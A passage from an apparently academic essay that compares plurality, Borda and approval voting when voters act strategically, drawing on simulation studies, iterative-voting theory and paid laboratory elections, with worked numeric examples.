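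Lehtinen also finds that approval voting has higher utilitarian efficiency than plurality, often close to 100 percent, although the difference is small under the assumptions most favourable to plurality. An approval voter can support a second candidate without abandoning the first, so misjudging the favourite's chances may do less harm. In one setting with *c* = 0.5, about 87 percent of the voters who ranked X second also approved X, compared with about 50 percent for Z and 12 percent for Y.

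### Results for the Borda count

When critics said that voters could manipulate his rule, Borda is said to have replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." In *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, Lehtinen (2007) reports that strategic voting usually raises the rule's utilitarian efficiency too. The simulations have 201 voters, who receive noisy signals of the candidates' Borda scores, and use the same link between intensity and ranking.

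A voter can misreport their ranking in two ways. They may want to bury their second choice by placing it last if their top two candidates are in a close race and they don't much like the second. Or they may want to promote their second choice to first place if their favourite looks beaten and they like the second choice a lot. Few voters bury a broadly liked candidate and many promote one, so both kinds of vote contribute to counterbalancing.

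Voters act strategically only if the expected net gain is above a threshold. Consider a voter with utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three candidates. The voter thinks their favourite has a 70 percent chance of outscoring their second choice and an 80 percent chance of outscoring their last choice, and that the second choice has a 70 percent chance of outscoring the last. Their expected net gain from burying the second choice is a little under 0.2, so they bury the second choice if the threshold is 0 but vote sincerely if it is 0.25.

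The threshold has a large effect on how many people vote strategically:

| Threshold | Share of voters who vote strategically |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 60–62% |
| 0.25 | 10–12% |
| 0.5 | 1.5–1.8% |

Lehtinen considers 0.25 the most plausible value, based on estimates of how common strategic voting is in real elections. Strategic voting raises utilitarian efficiency in all the main settings except those with a threshold of 0 and *c* above about 0.81, where most voters are strategic and intensity is only weakly related to ranking. Less reliable signals reduce the benefit only slightly.

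Widespread burying can elect a candidate with low total utility. In the nine-voter election, if A's four supporters bury B and B's three supporters bury A, the Borda scores are 8 for A, 8 for B and 11 for C. C wins with a total utility of 20, less than half of A's 43. If C's two supporters also promote B above C, B wins with 10 points to C's 9 and A's 8. Lehtinen also tested burying and promoting a second choice separately. Promoting a second choice raised welfare whatever the link between intensity and ranking, while burying raised it only when the link was strong.

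With three candidates, the only useful strategic vote under plurality is for the voter's second choice, so plurality voters have no equivalent of burying. This is a reason to expect strategic voting to help plurality more than Borda. Green-Armytage and colleagues similarly say that a successful compromise vote under plurality can raise or lower utilitarian efficiency, while successful burying under Borda probably lowers it.

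### Does strategic plurality overtake strategic Borda?

Lehtinen's papers don't establish that plurality beats Borda when voters are strategic. He comes closest in the 2008 paper, where he says that strategic behaviour seems to be most beneficial under approval voting and plurality, and refers readers to his earlier results for the comparison. In a large electorate at *c* = 0.5, sincere plurality and sincere Borda both start from one third, so whichever rule gained more from strategic voting would also finish ahead.

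But the two sets of simulations differ in too many ways to settle the matter. With 201 voters instead of 2,001, X's average lead over Z in total utility is only about 8 units, and that lead typically varies by about 6 by chance, so X is not the best candidate in roughly 7 percent of elections. Voters in the Borda simulations never learn how intense other people's preferences are, while plurality does best when voters know this. The Borda threshold applies to the expected net gain from a strategic vote, and the plurality threshold applies to how much a voter likes their second choice. Lehtinen states that the Borda paper makes no explicit comparison between rules.

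I think strategic plurality could plausibly beat strategic Borda when the link is strong and voters are well informed. At *c* = 1, Borda leads by 9 points with sincere voters, and the case for plurality is much weaker. A fair test would compare the two rules using the same voters, with the same information and willingness to vote strategically.

### Condorcet efficiency falls

Throughout Lehtinen's simulations, strategic voting lowers Borda's Condorcet efficiency. Under approval voting, Condorcet efficiency is relatively low when intensity and ranking are strongly linked, whether or not voters are strategic. He concludes that strategic votes and second approvals typically raise utilitarian efficiency but lower Condorcet efficiency, and he prefers the utilitarian winner when the two criteria conflict.

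Changing *c* in the model does not change any voter's ranking, so X, Y and Z remain equally likely to be the Condorcet winner. If strategic votes always elected X at *c* = 0.5, utilitarian efficiency would rise from 33 percent to nearly 100 percent, but Condorcet efficiency would fall to 33 percent, from about 76 percent under sincere plurality or 90 percent under sincere Borda.

Strategic voting can improve a rule's performance on both criteria at once. In the nine-voter election with *g* = 8, B is both the Condorcet winner and the utilitarian winner, so plurality does better on both when C's supporters switch. The criteria conflict sharply in Lehtinen's model because X's advantage comes entirely from preference intensities, which the rankings do not show.

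### What voters know about each other

Plurality's best results depend on voters knowing something about the intensity of other people's preferences. In the basic version, signals under plurality contain only the number of first places each candidate has. Lehtinen then mixes in each candidate's share of total utility. Plurality has considerably higher utilitarian efficiency when the signals consist entirely of these utility shares, plus noise, than when the shares make up only a fifth of the signals.

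Signals of this kind come close to revealing the utilitarian winner. At *c* = 0.5, X has about 36.1 percent of total utility, Z 33.3 and Y 30.6. The gaps of 2.8 points are more than twice the largest noise in the simulations, so most voters see X in the lead and few of X's supporters switch to another candidate. Lehtinen argues that real voters have indirect evidence of intensity, such as whether a candidate's views are radical or whether support is confined to one region. That seems reasonable, but ordinary polls of first choices don't measure intensity, and a popular compromise candidate may look hopeless in them.

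The same kind of information can make approval voting worse. Once Y looks certain to lose, almost all of Y's supporters approve their second choice, whether they like that candidate a lot or barely at all. X and Z then gain about equally from them. Z's supporters correctly expect a close race with X, so they give X fewer second approvals, and Z sometimes wins.

As a remedy, Lehtinen sets a minimum intensity in one series of runs, so that voters give a strategic vote or second approval only if their second choice is more than 20 percent of the way from their worst candidate to their best. He argues that someone with utilities of 1, 0.00001 and 0 would not really abandon their favourite, and points to Ralph Nader's votes in the 2000 US presidential election. At *c* = 0.5, this rule stops 40 percent of the voters who rank Y second from switching to Y, 20 percent of those who rank Z second from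 switching to Z, and nobody from switching to X.

With this threshold, plurality and approval voting both have very high utilitarian efficiency when full intensity information is available, but plurality's efficiency remains clearly lower with only first-place information. A low threshold is psychologically plausible, but it also guarantees that intensity affects the vote even when voters feel certain about who will lose.

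The results for the most confident voters are less reliable. To save computing time, the program looked up normal probabilities in a table with 8,001 entries and set very small ones to zero. At the smallest *σ*, with *c* = 0.5, all three chances of a tie were zero in 42 percent of cases. In those cases, approval voters named only their favourites, so approval voting behaved like sincere plurality. This never happened at the next smallest *σ*. Lehtinen advises caution about the results for the smallest *σ*, a value he also considers unrealistic.

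He also simulated approval voting with 21 voters, where strategic behaviour helped more clearly but utilitarian efficiency was lower throughout. All these simulations have three candidates, so they don't show whether voters in a larger field would abandon the right candidates.

### When only some voters are strategic

Counterbalancing can fail if some groups vote strategically and others don't. Lehtinen's 2010 simulations test this by having voters with certain rankings vote strategically while the rest vote sincerely. Under plurality, strategic voting does the most good when only the voters who rank X second are strategic, because X is then the only candidate who can gain strategic votes. If those voters are the only sincere ones, X can lose votes but not gain any, and Lehtinen calls the result a catastrophe.

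Approval voting has a different weakness, because strategic voters approve far fewer second choices than sincere voters do. If only Z's supporters are strategic, they withhold approval from X while other voters still approve Z as a second choice, and Z almost always wins. Z's supporters gain at the expense of the electorate, so they have no reason to stop. Under plurality, groups whose strategic votes lower total utility usually hurt themselves too, and would do better to vote sincerely if they knew the others were sincere.

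Approval voting usually had higher utilitarian efficiency than plurality in the simulations, but plurality did somewhat better when the only strategic voters were those holding two of the six rankings, chosen at random. When the strategic voters were instead a random half of the whole electorate, approval voting stayed ahead. Lehtinen sees no particular reason to expect real strategic voters to share a ranking, though they might if one party organised its supporters better than the others.

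In Chen and Yang's model of open primaries, which Ianovski and colleagues describe, one-sided strategy also does the most harm. Welfare was lowest when only the opposing party's voters were strategic and highest when all voters were. When all were strategic, the party's own voters chose a more moderate candidate to counter their opponents.

### Later tests

By contrast, Wilson (2013), in *Welfare implications of strategic voting*, found in preliminary work with Miranda Emery that strategic voting lowered average utility compared with sincere voting. They drew voters' preferences independently and tested plurality, Borda and other scoring rules under several theories of strategic behaviour. In most elections no single voter could change the result. Average utility fell at least slightly under every theory they tried, although under two of them more voters preferred the strategic result to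 the sincere one than the reverse.

This challenges the idea that strategic voting is generally beneficial, but it does not replicate Lehtinen's simulations. The preferences Wilson uses have no built-in link between intensity and ranking, and Lehtinen finds the largest gains when that link is present. In one of Wilson's theories, everyone votes for whichever of the two leading candidates they prefer, however strong or weak that preference is. Emery and Wilson, in *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games*, found that voters who try to limit their regret tend towards sincere ballots.

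Some independent evidence supports counterbalancing under Borda. Ianovski and colleagues describe work by Lu and others, who fitted a model of voters to election data from Dublin West and added a group of manipulators with incomplete information. The manipulators often had a very high chance of changing the result, but they never reduced the sincere voters' welfare by more than 5 percent. They were more likely to succeed when their candidate already had broad support.

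In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen (2015) uses his simulations to argue more broadly that researchers should stop judging rules by formal conditions that hold only for sincere ballots, because strategic voters can cause any rule to violate any condition that distinguishes it from other rules. On this view, even a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner from sincere ballots may fail to do so in practice. That is a good reason to study how people actually vote, but it doesn't show that the violations are equally common under every rule.

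Lehtinen's simulations also treat each election separately and take the candidates as given. Green-Armytage and colleagues warn that if plurality voters habitually compromise, a third party can hardly challenge two established ones, even with a better candidate. The established parties then face less competition and have less reason to perform well. A strategic vote that raises total utility in one election could therefore lower it in later ones.

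## Strategic votes in small groups

In a mass election, strategic votes matter only in large numbers, and some may offset others. On a hiring committee or a panel of judges, one member can often change the result alone. That member may also know, from asking colleagues, how they intend to vote.

### One member against the committee

Suppose a committee of five uses the Borda count to choose among six applicants:

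| Members | Sincere ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | P, Q, R, S, T, U |
| 1 | Q, P, R, S, T, U |

With sincere ballots, P is the first choice of four of the five members and beats Q by 24 points to 21. But if the fifth member buries P by submitting the ranking Q, R, S, T, U, P, then P drops to 20 points and Q wins. If every member's utilities fall evenly from 10 for a first choice to 0 for a last, Q's win lowers total utility from 48 to 42.

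More generally, suppose all but one of *n* voters rank P first and Q second, and the remaining voter ranks Q first and P second. P then leads Q by *n* − 2 points. With *m* candidates, the remaining voter can bury P by ranking it last, which takes *m* − 2 points from it. A single voter can therefore overturn everyone else's first choice whenever there are more candidates than voters, which is common when a small panel judges a long list.

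Under plurality, P has four votes to Q's one, and the fifth member can't change the result. A plurality voter can't bury a rival and can only desert a favourite, which helps only if another candidate they prefer to the winner is within about a vote of the lead. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage compares eight rules in simulations and finds that Borda is among the most vulnerable to strategic voting, while plurality is the most vulnerable to this kind of desertion, called "compromising".

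Burying a rival can also raise total utility, as it did in the uneven version of the nine-voter election. Two of A's supporters had to bury B for A to win outright, but one is enough if ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. Under that tie-breaking rule, no single voter can change the plurality result.

### Fifteen scoring rules and one strategic voter

Ianovski and colleagues simulated small panels in which one voter knows everyone else's ballot and submits whichever ranking gives that voter the best result, while the others vote sincerely. They tested 15 scoring rules under nine models of preferences, with 10,000 elections for each setting. Most simulations had ten voters and 3 to 100 candidates.

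They measured welfare in three ways, all based on voters' rankings. "Borda welfare" is the winner's average Borda score on a scale from 0 to 100. In the committee above, it falls from 96 to 84. "Rawls welfare" is the winner's score from the voter who ranks the winner lowest. "Nash welfare" is the geometric mean of the winner's scores, which is 0 if any voter ranks the winner last.

The simulations measure utility by Borda score, so we can't use them to judge whether plurality does better when preferences differ in intensity. They are more informative about how much each rule's performance improves or worsens when one voter votes strategically.

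Most rules lose welfare once there is a strategic voter. The biggest losses occur under rules whose points drop most steeply near the bottom of the ballot, because ranking a candidate last then hurts that candidate a lot. Borda's loss is noticeable but much smaller. Borda is rarely the best rule in this setting, but it "routinely does pretty well". Under impartial culture, it still gives the highest average Borda score with fewer than about 25 candidates. With more, a version that gives points only to the top half of the ballot is best.

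Plurality is one of the few rules that consistently gain from strategic voting. This makes sense because a strategic plurality vote can only elect a candidate who was already within about one vote of winning, and at least one voter beyond the candidate's original supporters must prefer that candidate to the original winner. Even after this gain, plurality is usually the worst of the 15 rules.

When voters and candidates are points in a one- or two-dimensional space and there are more than 12 candidates, a different rule has the highest average Borda score after manipulation. It gives one point to every candidate in the top half of a ballot and none to the rest. Candidates near the centre are in the top half of most ballots, so the strategic voter can do little more than choose which of them wins.

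### Panels that largely agree

Plurality does well in some models where voters have similar opinions. In a Mallows model, every voter's ranking is a noisy copy of one reference ranking. Each pair of candidates that a voter orders differently from the reference multiplies the probability of that voter's ranking by *φ*, a number between 0 and 1. With *φ* = 0.5, a ranking with one pair reversed is half as likely as the reference ranking.

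In the simulations with *φ* = 0.5, the rules that do best on average Borda score after manipulation have points that fall steeply at the top of the ballot, and plurality does about as well. One strategic voter can overturn the best candidate's lead more easily under Borda than under plurality. With ten voters and 30 candidates, the best candidate can expect about five first places and the second best about half as many, and a strategic voter can move only one plurality vote. Under Borda, the best candidate's average lead is less than 7 points, and a voter whose true second choice is that candidate can take away 28 by ranking them last.

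The damage to Borda shrinks as the number of candidates grows. Ianovski and colleagues attribute this to growing agreement about who is best, but in their model the share of voters who put the best candidate first falls from 57 percent with three candidates to 50 percent with many. A likelier reason is that the strategic voter's favourite is usually only a place or two below the best candidate in the reference ranking. With 100 candidates, one place is about 1 percent of the welfare scale.

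Figure skating gives a more realistic example. Ianovski and colleagues took the judges' rankings from one event with 30 skaters, chosen because the judges disagreed more than usual, and built panels by drawing from those rankings at random. There is still a clear best skater, whom every reasonable rule elects when all judges are sincere. With one strategic judge:

- plurality performs very well, since one judge has little power over a candidate whom many others rank first;
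- rules with points that fall steeply at the top are vulnerable on small panels, but become safe at about ten judges;
- Borda becomes safe only at about 50 judges;
- rules that punish last places most heavily are still vulnerable with 100 judges.

Plurality's success depends on the panel sharing one idea of quality. When Ianovski and colleagues instead drew voters from two equally large groups, each with its own random reference ranking, rules whose points drop steeply from the top rank did poorly again. Agreement doesn't always favour plurality, though. In a model fitted to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, every rule converges on fatty tuna as the number of voters grows, but Borda converges much faster than plurality.

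### When the others can reply

The fifth committee member's trick works because nobody responds to it. If members can still change their ballots, any of the other four can move Q to last place. Q then drops from 21 points to 17, P wins again with 20, and the fifth member has no further way to elect Q.

Researchers call this process iterative voting. Everyone starts with a sincere ballot. Voters then take turns, and each may change their ballot to get the best immediate result, without thinking ahead. The process ends when no voter can gain by changing alone. A scheduling poll in which people can see each other's answers and revise their own works somewhat like this, as do successive opinion polls before an election.

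The sincere start matters because if everyone began by voting for a candidate they all hated, no single voter could change the result by switching, and the process would end there.

*How Bad Is Selfish Voting?* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) examines how much strategic voting can lower the quality of the winner. It defines a candidate's quality as the score the candidate would get from sincere ballots under the rule in use. For plurality, this is the number of voters who like the candidate best.

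By this standard, plurality loses at most one point. Brânzei and colleagues prove that a voter who changes their plurality ballot always moves their vote from a losing candidate to one who then wins. The winning score therefore never falls, and a candidate who starts two votes behind can never catch up.

Negative plurality, also called veto, also loses at most one point with three candidates, but it can do much worse with four or more. In one example with ten candidates and 377 voters, only two voters rank the sincere winner last, yet a long series of replies ends by electing a candidate whom 337 rank last. The ratio between the two candidates' sincere scores is 375 to 40, and in general, with *m* candidates, it can be at least *m* − 1.

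For Borda with four or more candidates, the worst ratio grows in proportion to the number of voters. The best possible score grows no faster than that, so these elections can end with a winner whom almost everybody ranks last. Under Borda, the replies may also cycle forever.

Brânzei and colleagues call the results "very good" for plurality and "very bad" for Borda, but they also describe their choice of quality measure as perhaps the most debatable part of the model. Each rule is marked on its own scale. A bound on lost first places says little about total utility, as this election with 14 voters shows:

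| Voters | First | Second | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | X | Z | Y |
| 5 | Y | X | Z |
| 3 | Z | Y | X |
| 1 | Z | X | Y |

X and Y have five votes each under plurality, and X wins the tie alphabetically. The replies then go as follows:

1. One of the three voters who rank Z, Y, X switches to Y, who leads by 6 to 5.
2. The voter who ranks Z, X, Y switches to X, who wins the tie at 6 each.
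3. Another of the three switches to Y, who wins by 7 to 6, and nobody can gain by changing again.

Y has as many sincere first places as X, so there is no loss on the measure used by Brânzei and colleagues. But if second choices are worth half as much as first choices, total utility falls, since X has 16 Borda points and Y has 13.

### The average effect of replies under plurality

*Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) separates voters' utilities from the voting rule. Voters still use plurality, but their second and lower choices may have any value, provided that every voter gives the same utility to the same rank. The worst possible loss then grows in proportion to the number of voters instead of staying at one point. With three candidates and Borda points as utilities, it is at least *n*/3 − 2.

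Under impartial culture, repeated plurality raises total utility on average, whatever order the voters move in, because it breaks near-ties by a head-to-head vote. When exactly two candidates are in contention, the supporters of the other candidates decide between them, and Kavner and Xia prove that the one whom a majority prefers wins. This lowered total utility in the 14-voter election, where a majority of 8 to 6 preferred Y. Simulations with four candidates, Borda utilities and 10 million elections for each size of electorate also showed an average gain.

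Their theorem says that the average gain in total utility does not shrink to nothing as the electorate grows. For three candidates, we can estimate its size:

- Under impartial culture, the chance that exactly two candidates are within reach of winning is about 1.47/√*n*. That is 15 percent with 100 voters and 1.5 percent with 10,000.
- In those elections, the replies add an average of about 0.23√*n* × (*u*₂ − *u*₃) to total utility, where *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the values of a second and a last choice.
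- Multiplying the two gives an average gain of about 0.34 × (*u*₂ − *u*₃), however many people vote.

With Borda points as utilities, the gain from the replies is about a third of a point. Winners under sincere plurality score about 0.113√*n* points less than winners under sincere Borda, which is 1.1 points with 100 voters and 11 with 10,000. The replies therefore close about 30 percent of that gap with 100 voters and 3 percent with 10,000.

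Strategic replies can raise or lower average welfare, depending on the electorate. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) studies an electorate in which a share *p* of voters rank A, B, C and an equal share rank B, C, A. The rest rank C first, and half of them prefer A to B. The share *p* is between 1/3 and 1/2, so the contest is nearly always between A and B. With an odd number of voters, replies raise average welfare. With an even number, they raise it if *p* is below 0.4 and lower it if *p* is above 0.4.

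One extra voter can matter this much because it changes which candidate stays in place when C's supporters split evenly. A's supporters rank B second, while B's supporters rank A last, so B brings more utility than A when they have equal first-place support. Replies that replace A with B therefore increase utility a lot, and replies that replace B with A reduce it by the same amount. These changes are almost equally common, except when C's supporters split evenly and the original winner stays in place. Such a split keeps A in place when the number of voters is even, which prevents some of the good changes, and keeps B in place when the number is odd.

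This electorate is very artificial, but it shows that the gain under impartial culture does not hold for every electorate. Kavner and Xia describe the other simulations and the experiments with human voters as inconclusive. Wilson and Emery also found some theories of strategic behaviour slightly harmful, including repeated best replies in a fixed order. Their finding does not directly contradict Kavner and Xia, because it covers Borda and other rules as well as plurality.

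### Repeated voting on both criteria

Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues (2013), in *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting*, limited voters to simple ballot changes that require little information. In the most effective version, a voter considers the candidates their ballot already ranks above the current winner, picks out those who would win if moved to the top, and moves their favorite of these there. They also tested Reijngoud and Endriss's "2-pragmatist", a voter who ranks first whichever of the two current leaders they prefer.

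In 10,000 impartial-culture elections with five candidates and a Condorcet winner, these changes clearly raised plurality's Condorcet efficiency. The increase was larger with 20 voters than with 60 or more. Instant runoff reached an efficiency of over 95 percent, but the Borda count's efficiency did not improve. The simulations do not test Borda's main weakness, because none of the permitted changes lets a voter move a rival to the bottom of the ballot.

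A second version of the study by Grandi and colleagues also measured the winner's sincere Borda score. It compared ten voters choosing among 25 options, as in a scheduling poll, with 500 voters choosing among five candidates. The second voter had a 10 percent chance of copying the first, and later voters copied earlier ones in a similar way, so preferences were somewhat alike. Repeated voting raised Condorcet efficiency for every rule except Borda, and the increase was larger in the small group. For the same rules, the winner's Borda score rose very little, though more when preferences were less alike.

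Condorcet efficiency and welfare therefore moved in the same direction here, whereas Lehtinen found that strategic voting typically raised one and lowered the other. The results differ partly because welfare was measured here by Borda scores, which come from the same head-to-head votes as the Condorcet criterion and leave out preference intensity.

In the small group, plurality voters stopped changing their ballots after an average of three changes and at most nine. When Grandi and colleagues drew 500 voters from real film ratings or skating results, at least one voter changed their ballot in only about 5 to 10 of 10,000 elections, because the voters agreed so much.

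If all plurality voters are 2-pragmatists, the result is the same as a runoff between the two leaders, and with three candidates it is also the same as instant runoff. Based on the earlier figures for those rules, plurality is then about 2 percentage points behind sincere Borda on Condorcet efficiency with five candidates, and about 1 point behind on utilitarian efficiency in the German survey data. But those figures come from large electorates, where first-place support usually identifies two strong candidates. When ten people choose among 25 options, the two leaders may have only two or three votes each. A widely liked option with one first place or none never reaches the runoff, even if the voters are willing to compromise.

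## Laboratory elections with paid voters

The voters in a laboratory election are people, usually students, whose pay depends on which candidate wins. They choose how to vote, whereas simulated voters follow whatever strategy a researcher writes for them. The candidates are only labels on a screen, so participants have little reason besides the money to prefer one to another.

Because the experimenter sets the payments, the experimenter can measure both Condorcet efficiency and welfare in the same elections, and can also tell which ballots are sincere and which are best responses. A best response is a ballot that earns the voter as much as possible given how the others vote.

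Some participants care about more than their own payment. In *Voting for Compromises*, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2022) asked 180 people to rank the options once more after voting. One randomly chosen person's ranking would decide the result for their group, and participants were told this, so nobody could gain by misreporting. At least once, 11 to 13 percent ranked an option that paid everyone equally above the one that paid them most, and 10 to 17 percent ranked the option with the highest total payment above it. Payments are therefore a good measure of utility for most participants, but not for all.

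### Bassi's experiment

The laboratory result in favour of plurality comes from Bassi's *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (2015). According to Ianovski and colleagues, five voters chose among four candidates by plurality, the Borda count or approval voting. Bassi measured welfare by the sum of the participants' payments and compared the results with predictions for sincere voters and for fully strategic voters. Plurality came first on welfare and last on Condorcet efficiency.

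Participants voted sincerely most often under plurality, and they also chose their best response most often under that rule. Under Borda, they departed from their true rankings the most, but without finding the best response. Approval voting was in between.

One possible reason is the number of ballots to choose from. With four candidates, a voter has 4 possible ballots under plurality, 15 under approval voting (not counting a blank one) and 24 under Borda. The effect of a Borda ballot is also harder to work out, because each ballot changes several candidates' scores at once.

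### How many steps ahead voters think

Bassi analysed the ballots with a level-*k* model, which classifies people by how many steps of strategic reasoning they take. A level-0 voter ignores what the others will do. A level-1 voter assumes everyone else is at level 0 and casts the best ballot in response. A level-2 voter does the same but assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

We can apply the model to the nine-voter election if we assume that level-0 voters are sincere, that a random draw settles ties, and that voters who cannot change the result vote sincerely.

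| Voters | Plurality | Borda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 0 | A 4, B 3, C 2: A wins | A 11, B 12, C 4: B wins |
| Level 1 | A 4, B 5, C 0: B wins | A 11, B 8, C 8: A wins |

Under plurality, each of C's two supporters expects A to lead B by 4 to 3 and sees that one more vote for B would produce a tie. Both switch to B, and B wins. Under Borda, each of A's four supporters expects B to lead A by 12 to 11 and sees that ranking B last would produce a tie. All four rank B last, each expecting to be the only one, and B's score falls to 8, below A's 11.

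With one step of reasoning by voters, the two rules swap winners, so plurality now elects the Condorcet winner and Borda does not. In the even version, total utility is 60 under plurality and 55 under Borda, so plurality does better on both criteria. In the uneven version, the totals are 36 and 67, so plurality does better on Condorcet efficiency but worse on welfare, the reverse of Bassi's result.

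### Removing dominated votes

Voters could solve every election in Bassi's experiment by repeatedly eliminating dominated votes. A vote is dominated if some other vote never gives the voter a worse result, however the others vote, and sometimes gives a better one. Once all voters have discarded their dominated votes, other votes may become dominated, and they discard those too. The election is solvable if only one result remains at the end.

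The nine-voter election is solvable under plurality:

1. Voting for the candidate you like least is dominated by voting for your favourite, so nobody does it.
2. Seven of the nine voters like C least, so C can get at most 2 votes. The other seven votes go to A or B, and one of them must get at least 4. C cannot win.
3. With only A and B in contention, everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer. C's supporters move to B, who wins by 5 to 4.

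All nine voters are then casting a best response, and seven of them are also voting for their favourite. This is how plurality can have high rates of both best responses and votes for a favourite. The same reasoning works under approval voting, where B wins by 5 approvals to A's 4.

Under Borda it fails at the second step. Nobody ranks their least-liked candidate first, but any of the seven may rank C second to hurt their favourite's rival. If all seven do, C gets 7 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 11 points, well above the average of 9. C could therefore win, so voters can't safely ignore C.

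Buenrostro and Dhillon (2003), in *Scoring Rule Voting Games and Dominance Solvability*, give a general condition for three candidates. If a rule gives *s* points for a second place, with *s* below 1/2, an election is solvable whenever the share of voters who rank the same candidate last is greater than

(2 − *s*) / (3(1 − *s*)).

The condition guarantees that this candidate scores below average even if all the voters who like them least put them second and every other voter puts them first. For plurality, the required share of voters who like the candidate least is two thirds, and the nine-voter election meets it with seven ninths. At *s* = 1/4 the share must exceed seven ninths, so the same election narrowly fails. As *s* approaches Borda's 1/2, the required share approaches unanimity. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an election that fails them may still be solvable.

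In *Scoring rule voting games and dominance solvability*, the published version of the paper, Buenrostro, Dhillon and Vida (2013) confirm that the Condorcet winner is elected when the conditions hold. They also conclude that approval voting does best by their criteria. Since strategic voting can lead plurality to elect the Condorcet winner, plurality's low Condorcet efficiency in Bassi's laboratory is not a general result of solvable elections. It must depend on her four-candidate preference profiles, the payments, and how people actually voted. Buenrostro and Dhillon cite earlier experiments in which people rarely chose a dominated option themselves but usually stopped after one to three rounds of eliminating dominated options.

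### Two ways plurality could have led on welfare

Two explanations fit the pattern, and both are conjectures.

Some of Bassi's elections may have resembled the uneven version of the nine-voter election, where sincere plurality voting produces more welfare by electing someone other than the Condorcet winner. The high rate of best responses under plurality doesn't rule this out, because when everyone votes sincerely in the nine-voter election, A wins and seven of the nine voters are casting a best response.

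Plurality could also lead on welfare, despite lower Condorcet efficiency, when both criteria favor the same candidate. In the even version, B is both the Condorcet winner and the utilitarian winner, with a total of 60, while A has 55 and C only 20. Suppose plurality elects B half the time and A half the time. Its Condorcet efficiency is 50 percent and its average total is 57.5. Suppose Borda elects B 80 percent of the time, but in the remaining 20 percent A's and B's supporters bury each other's candidate and C wins. Borda's Condorcet efficiency is 80 percent, but its average total is only 52. Plurality has the higher average because when it fails to elect B it elects A, whose total is only 5 lower, while Borda's failures elect C, whose total is 40 lower.

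Many insincere Borda ballots were not best responses. This fits the second explanation, since such ballots can elect candidates whom hardly anyone wants. Other experiments give some idea of how often such candidates win.

### A majority that must agree on one candidate

Much of the laboratory work on voting rules deals with a divided majority. In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993) ran plurality elections in which a majority of voters split between two similar candidates and a minority supported a third. With ten voters, for example, the two similar candidates might have three supporters each and the third might have four. If everyone votes sincerely, the third candidate wins despite being the Condorcet loser.

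Forsythe and colleagues kept the majority below two thirds, so removing dominated votes does not determine the winner. In the ten-voter example, the third candidate can still win with four votes if the other six split evenly. The majority has to unite behind one of its two candidates, but its preferences don't determine which one. The Condorcet loser won significantly less often when opinion polls were held before the vote. The winner was then usually whichever majority candidate was listed first on the ballot, which suggests that voters used the order of the names to coordinate. A shared history of identical elections also helped.

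The same researchers then compared plurality, approval voting and Borda in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Way Elections*. Condorcet losers occasionally won under every rule, with or without polls. As Doi and Nakamura emphasise, Borda never elects a Condorcet loser from sincere ballots, so those it elected here must have won because voters misreported their rankings. Under plurality the contest usually narrowed to two candidates, while close three-way races were common under the other two rules. Polls also predicted the result better under plurality.

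A majority may also be divided because its members don't know which candidate is better. In *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2012) gave each majority voter an imperfect private signal about which of two candidates would pay the whole majority more. A minority supported a third candidate, whom the majority liked least.

Suppose there are seven majority voters and five minority voters, and each majority voter has a signal about which of the majority's two candidates is better. Each signal is right two times in three. If the seven follow their signals under plurality, they often split 4 to 3, and the minority candidate wins 56 percent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. If they agree in advance on one candidate, they always defeat the minority but pick the better candidate only half the time, because they ignore their signals.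 Under approval voting, four of them could approve both majority candidates while the other three follow their signals. The leading majority candidate then has at least 6 approvals, so the minority always loses, and the better candidate wins 74 percent of the time.

The participants behaved much like this. Under plurality, every group followed its signals when the minority was small. When the minority was large, every group settled on one candidate, but slowly. Under approval voting, many participants always approved both majority candidates and many others always approved one. Participants made fewer strategic mistakes under approval voting than under plurality, and majority voters earned more in every version of the experiment. Those earnings leave out the minority, so they don't quite measure total welfare.

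### A compromise that nobody ranks first

In Granic's *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (2016), 336 participants voted in groups of seven, with these payoffs:

| Voters | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Total for all seven | 440 | 460 | 500 | 560 |

Everyone ranks D second. D is the Condorcet winner and has the highest total, so the two criteria agree. B is the Condorcet loser but wins under plurality if everyone votes sincerely.

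Each group held eight elections in a row and saw each result. Participants then joined new groups and repeated this twice. Some knew the whole payoff table, and others knew only their own payoffs. Granic measured welfare on a scale from 0 (A wins) to 1 (D wins).

| Rule | Informed voters: D wins | Informed voters: welfare | Uninformed voters: D wins | Uninformed voters: welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
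| Plurality | 54% | 0.63 | 9% | 0.36 |
| Approval voting | 75% | 0.84 | 62% | 0.73 |
| Borda | 73% | 0.83 | 72% | 0.83 |

Plurality comes last on both criteria whether or not voters are informed, but the gap is far wider when they aren't. Nobody ranks D first, so D gets no votes under sincere plurality voting, and the published results don't show that D is popular. Uninformed majority voters learned to stop voting for their favourites, but they switched to A or C and gave D only about a tenth of their votes. Informed majority voters gave D more than half of theirs. Under approval voting and Borda, D gets support from the first election, and everyone can see it in the results.

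B's supporters lost the most from the lack of information. Their average earnings fell from 82.6 to 75.0 units per election. B won more often when voters were uninformed, but so did A and C, which pay B's supporters much less than D does.

The gap between plurality and the other two rules narrowed as voters gained experience. In the last election of the final series, informed plurality groups elected D 75 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for approval voting and 85 percent for Borda, and the differences were not significant. Uninformed plurality groups had elected D only 38 percent of the time, and their welfare was 0.51, compared with 0.82 under approval voting and 0.88 under Borda.

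These results count against the idea that plurality's misses do little harm to welfare. The shares of elections that each candidate won imply that when informed plurality voters failed to elect D, the winner's total averaged about 460 units, because they mostly elected B. Informed Borda voters failed to elect D less often, and when they did, the loss was smaller, with the winner's total averaging about 474 units.

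### Payoffs that separate the criteria

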